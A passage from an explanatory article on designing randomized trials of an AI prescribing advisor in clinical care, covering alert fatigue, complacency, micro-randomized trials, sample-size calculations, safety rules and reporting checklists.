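Researchers can randomize individual cases, so that the same clinician sees challenges in some and not in others. This design needs the fewest clinicians, because each serves as their own comparison. But what clinicians learn from the advisor and any fatigue or carelessness it causes carry over into the cases without challenges.

The invented doctors described earlier write 50 wrong prescriptions per 1,000 on their own. With an advisor they become complacent and write 80, then correct all but 48 when they see its challenges. They don't know in advance which challenges the software will hide, so they are equally careless in every case, and all 80 errors remain when the challenges are hidden. The researchers would compare 80 with 48 and conclude that the advisor cuts errors by 40%, when it really cuts them from 50 to 48.

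Fatigue also distorts the result, because a clinician who sees only half of the challenges will probably tire of them more slowly than one who sees them all. The trial will therefore overstate how well the advisor would work in full use.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, calculated the size of such distortions under simple models of behaviour. Suppose people in a long trial see advice in half of cases, the algorithm is right 80% of the time, and experience can change how often people agree with it by up to 20 percentage points. If people gradually agree more, the trial underestimates the gain in accuracy by 6 points. If they gradually tire of its mistakes, the trial overestimates the gain by about 1 point. In these models, people's unaided work stays the same, so they leave out the carelessness in the example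 above.

Seeing advice only some of the time may also change how people treat it. In a Wisconsin trial, a judge saw a risk score for defendants with even case numbers but not for those with odd ones. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* suggests that a judge in this position might ignore the score altogether to treat all defendants consistently.

Randomizing people, as Agweyu's team did in Kenya, avoids most of these problems, but some mixing still occurred. The team reports that 306 patients saw officers from both groups, and that a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to AI Consult. Officers in the same clinic could also pass on what they had learned. Such mixing makes the groups more alike and can hide a real effect.

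Randomizing whole sites prevents most of it. But a trial with 16 clinics has only eight in each group, so one unusual clinic can change the result. Site randomization is worth that risk when staff share patients closely or when the advisor changes how a whole clinic works.

Few researchers test whether the effect of algorithmic assistance changes over time. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, and only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lasted after the assistance ended. The median participant made 28 decisions. This was a rapid review by one person and an AI tool, so the counts are approximate.

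### Micro-randomized trials

In a *micro-randomized trial*, software decides at random, many times for each participant, whether to deliver a message. In a trial of an AI advisor, the software randomly shows or withholds each challenge when it is due. Researchers then compare how often the final decision is right with and without the challenge. This counts both the errors that challenges correct and the right decisions they overturn. Repeating the comparison each month shows whether the benefit is fading.

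*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) describes how this worked in HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk. Five times a day for six weeks, the app had a 60% chance of sending an activity suggestion. It never sent one to someone who seemed to be driving or already walking. A wristband counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes.

The 44 adults in the study provided up to 9,240 randomized moments. A suggestion added 35 steps (14%) on average, just short of statistical significance. At the start of the study it added 167 steps (66%), but the effect then diminished. Analyzing only the average would have missed the strong early effect and its decline.

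The effect may have faded because people grew used to the suggestions and stopped reading them, or because they began to walk at those times anyway, which would shrink the difference even though the app was working. The effect of challenges could fade in a similar way as clinicians learn from them, because the errors they still make may be the ones they are hardest to persuade about.

A micro-randomized trial of an advisor measures the effect of one more challenge on people who already receive many, but not the effect of receiving half as many for a year. The trial of BariFit, an app for people who had had weight-loss surgery, was designed to answer both kinds of question. It randomized text messages daily, but assigned each person at the start to one strategy for setting step goals over the whole four months. The frequency of challenges is also a strategy, so a trial should assign each clinician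 to one frequency from the start.

### A trial of how often to challenge

The following design would test whether frequent challenges do more harm than good. Researchers randomly assign clinicians to four groups. In three, the advisor challenges a decision when it estimates the chance of an error to be at least 20% (the sensitive setting), 40% (the middle setting) or 60% (the strict setting). In the fourth, it runs in shadow mode. Every group still receives warnings about a short list of lethal errors.

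The trial lasts a year. In the first month the advisor runs in shadow mode for everyone, which shows how each clinician works without it. The groups then use their assigned settings for nine months. Twelve weeks, the length of the Kenyan trial, would probably be too short, since responses to the nearly hard stop and to the alerts about recruiting patients kept falling after that point.

In month 11 the advisor returns to shadow mode for everyone, and the researchers tell clinicians it is off. This *withdrawal test* measures how well people work after losing the aid.

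| Hypothesis | Measure | Primary comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent challenges cause alert fatigue | Correction rate for warranted challenges with a score of at least 60% | Sensitive and strict settings, months 8–10 |
| The advisor causes complacency | First-draft error rate | All three advisor groups and the shadow group, months 8–10 |
| The advisor weakens unaided skill | Error rate without challenges | All three advisor groups and the shadow group, month 11 |
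| Fewer challenges leave fewer errors | Error rate after any challenge | Strict and sensitive settings, months 8–10 |

The fatigue comparison includes only decisions with scores of at least 60%, because every setting challenges those. The sensitive setting also produces many weaker challenges, which clinicians would accept less often even if they weren't tired. If fatigue lowers acceptance, the gap between the groups should also be larger in months 8–10 than at the start.

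Clinicians may learn from challenges and write better first drafts, which could hide some complacency. The withdrawal test helps separate the two effects, because clinicians should become careful again once they know nothing is checking their work. If drafts improve in month 11, when the advisor is off, complacency was probably making them worse before then.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a more thorough design, in which some people start using the algorithm and others stop, both at staggered times. Comparing newcomers with long-term users on the same date separates the effect of experience from changes in season or workload. In their simulations of alert fatigue, this design estimated the overall effect more accurately than randomizing cases did, but only when fatigue was strong and there were more than about 5,800 decision-makers. A less demanding substitute is to give the shadow group the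 strict setting in month 12 and compare these newcomers with the clinicians who had that setting before. The month's break may have refreshed the experienced group, so the comparison would tend to underestimate fatigue.

The three settings differ in accuracy as well as frequency, because a lower threshold adds challenges that are less often warranted. A hospital with enough clinicians could add a fifth group that uses the strict setting but hides a random half of its low-risk challenges. Those clinicians would see fewer challenges, but of the same quality, so any difference from the full strict group would come from frequency. Hiding challenges at random would also create a micro-randomized trial within the fifth group.

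Testing four hypotheses raises the chance of a false positive. Dividing the usual 5% threshold equally among them solves this, but requires about 42% more people. The researchers can instead test the hypotheses in the order the table lists them, stop at the first one that isn't significant, and report the remaining results as estimates.

### How many people the trial needs

For a trial with two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a two-sided 5% test, the number of patients in each group is approximately

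*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates in the two groups. The formula assumes that patients are independent, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The *intra-cluster correlation* measures how similar they are. If each clinician sees *m* patients and this correlation is ρ, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many patients. With 91 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is 1.9.

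| Change to detect | Patients per group before clustering | Patients per group after clustering | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions with an error, from 30% to 25% | 1,250 | 2,400 | 26 |
| Treatment failure, from 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,500 | 225 |
| Death or hospital admission, from 0.4% to 0.3% | 54,700 | 104,000 | 1,140 |

Agweyu and colleagues planned for a much larger effect, a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They used a multiplier of 1.5 and allowed for losing 10% of patients, which gave a target of 9,000 patients and 100 officers.

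Following the same clinicians for longer helps only up to a point. As *m* grows, the number of clinicians needed in each group falls toward a minimum of *n* × ρ. For a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, with a correlation of 0.01, that minimum is 108. The Kenyan trial had 52 officers in one group and 51 in the other, so with that correlation it couldn't have reached 80% power to detect this change, however many patients the officers saw.

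Randomizing sites requires even more patients. The Kenyan trial had about 584 patients per clinic. If the correlation within a clinic were only 0.005, randomizing clinics would require 3.9 times as many patients as the basic formula gives.

Comparing two settings of an advisor requires many more decisions than comparing an advisor with none. In the earlier invented example, two advisors checked 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong. After corrections, 60 errors remained with the sensitive advisor and 49 with the stricter one. Before adjusting for clustering, a trial would need about 410 decisions per group to distinguish the stricter advisor from no advisor, but 6,700 to distinguish it from the sensitive one.

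Fatigue is easier to detect. If clinicians correct their decisions after 70% of warranted challenges with the strict setting and 60% with the sensitive one, each group needs about 350 warranted challenges before adjusting for clustering. Clinicians probably vary a lot in how they respond, so a correlation of 0.1 between one clinician's responses is a more cautious assumption here. With ten warranted challenges per clinician, the multiplier is again 1.9, and each group needs about 67 clinicians. This is why fatigue is tested first and the final error rate last.

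### Errors or patient outcomes

A trial needs far fewer patients to detect a change in errors than a change in outcomes. Suppose an advisor cuts the share of visits with an error from 30% to 25%, and 1 in 20 visits with an error leads to treatment failure. Treatment failures would then fall by 0.25 percentage points, for example from 2.0% to 1.75%. Detecting that drop would take about 46,000 patients per group before adjusting for clustering, 37 times as many as detecting the change in errors.

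But a better process doesn't always help people. The kidney-injury alerts changed what doctors did without improving patients' outcomes. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, a micro-randomized trial of people with high blood pressure, found that notifications increased their use of an app but not their short-term physical activity, so measuring only app use would have made the notifications look successful.

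A reasonable compromise is to use a process measure that is close to the harm, such as serious errors that remain when the patient leaves, as judged by reviewers who don't know which group the clinician was in. More complete notes should not count as an improvement. The researchers should still collect patient outcomes and report the range of effects consistent with them. In the Kenyan trial, the range was from 13 fewer to 1 more treatment failure per 1,000 patients, which makes a large increase in failures unlikely but doesn't establish a benefit.

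### Withholding warnings and planting errors

The argument for a group without challenges is that nobody yet knows whether the advisor helps overall, and those patients receive the care they would have had anyway. That argument is weaker when an individual warning is very probably right. If the software detects a tenfold overdose, uncertainty about the advisor's average effect doesn't justify hiding the warning. In Penda's earlier study, one patient died after AI Consult generated red alerts that the officer couldn't see.

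This is why the design above shows warnings about lethal errors to every group. The trial therefore can't measure the value of those warnings, but a hospital would be least willing to remove them. For other serious errors, a clinician outside the trial could read the shadow group's challenges each evening and contact patients who may be in danger. That would reduce any difference in patient outcomes between the groups, but not the difference in errors recorded at the end of the visit.

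Shadow mode on its own raises fewer problems. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, American ethics boards usually review such studies faster, but they must decide whether the software counts as a medical device.

Researchers should never plant a wrong challenge in a real patient's care, because the clinician might give up the right treatment. They should instead plant challenges in simulations and errors in the records of invented patients. Clinicians should agree beforehand to be tested without being told when, and should learn their results afterwards. Their managers should not see individual scores.

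### Stopping rules and changes to the model

An independent safety board should review serious incidents during the trial. The Kenyan trial's board did this after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the trial. A board has to examine cases individually because waiting for a statistically significant difference in deaths would take too long. This happened in the hard-stop trial, which was stopped because of four delayed treatments. The board should be able to stop one setting and let the others continue.

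This trial of fatigue should have no rule for stopping early for benefit, because people respond best in the first months. Repeated checks also make false positives more likely. If the board tests for a benefit five times at the 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of finding one that isn't there. Agweyu and colleagues also set no rule for stopping early for benefit.

The model, its instructions and its thresholds should stay fixed during the trial. Agweyu and colleagues used a named release of GPT-4o and kept its instructions under version control. If a dangerous fault appears or the supplier withdraws the model, the researchers should run the new version on a fixed set of test cases, adjust its thresholds to keep the number of challenges about the same, and then switch every group on the same day. They can then compare results from before and after the change.

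Better models will be available by the end of a year-long trial, as they were after the Kenyan one. The researchers should therefore report how many challenges people received and how many were warranted, so that readers can apply the results to newer advisors.

### Reporting standards

Three checklists cover AI studies in medicine. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for small, early live studies, SPIRIT-AI (2020) is for the protocols of randomized trials, and CONSORT-AI (2020) is for their results. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 article, recommends using DECIDE-AI when studying automation bias and overrides. It says researchers following the other two should specify the AI system and its inputs, how people interact with it, and how errors and updates will be handled.

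SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI add items to general checklists for trials. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* has since replaced the 2013 checklist, and the *CONSORT 2025 statement* has replaced the 2010 one. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues wrote the CONSORT-AI items for the 2010 checklist, in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. A new trial should therefore use the 2025 checklists with the 2020 AI items, plus CONSORT's extension for cluster trials if it randomizes clinicians or sites.

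Shadow mode has no formal guidelines yet. mivision, an Australian trade publication, reports that a group called Project CANAIRI is developing some.

### A protocol skeleton

The numbers below follow from the assumptions above. A hospital should replace them with its own results from shadow mode.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Does a lower threshold for challenges cause alert fatigue, and does the advisor make unaided work worse? |
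| Participants | 280 clinicians who prescribe regularly and consent to take part |
| Randomization | By clinician, balanced within each site, with 70 in each group |
| Groups | Challenges at 20%, 40% or 60% estimated chance of error; shadow mode |
| Shown to everyone | Warnings about a published list of lethal errors |
| Timetable | Month 1: shadow mode for all. Months 2–10: assigned settings. Month 11: shadow mode for all. Month 12: strict setting for the former shadow group |
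| First comparison | Correction rate for warranted challenges scored at least 60%, sensitive and strict settings, months 8–10 |
| Later comparisons, in order | First-draft errors; errors in month 11; errors remaining after challenges |
| Records | Every first draft, score, challenge, response and final decision, with times |
| Case review | Two independent reviewers who don't know the group; at least ten warranted challenges per clinician in the first comparison, and 20 randomly chosen drafts per clinician in months 8–10 and again in month 11 |
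| Power | 80% to detect correction rates of 60% and 70%, or a rise in first-draft errors from 10% to 13% |
| Patient outcomes | Deaths, admissions and treatment failures, reported with confidence intervals |
| Safety | Daily outside review of serious hidden challenges; independent board reviews after month 2 and then every two months |
| Stopping | Any setting can stop for harm; no early stopping for benefit |
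| Model changes | None, except for a dangerous fault or loss of the model; same day in every group |
| Analysis | By assigned group, allowing for clustering by clinician and site, under a plan published before month 1 |
| Reporting | SPIRIT 2025 with SPIRIT-AI for the protocol; CONSORT 2025 with CONSORT-AI and the cluster extension for the results |
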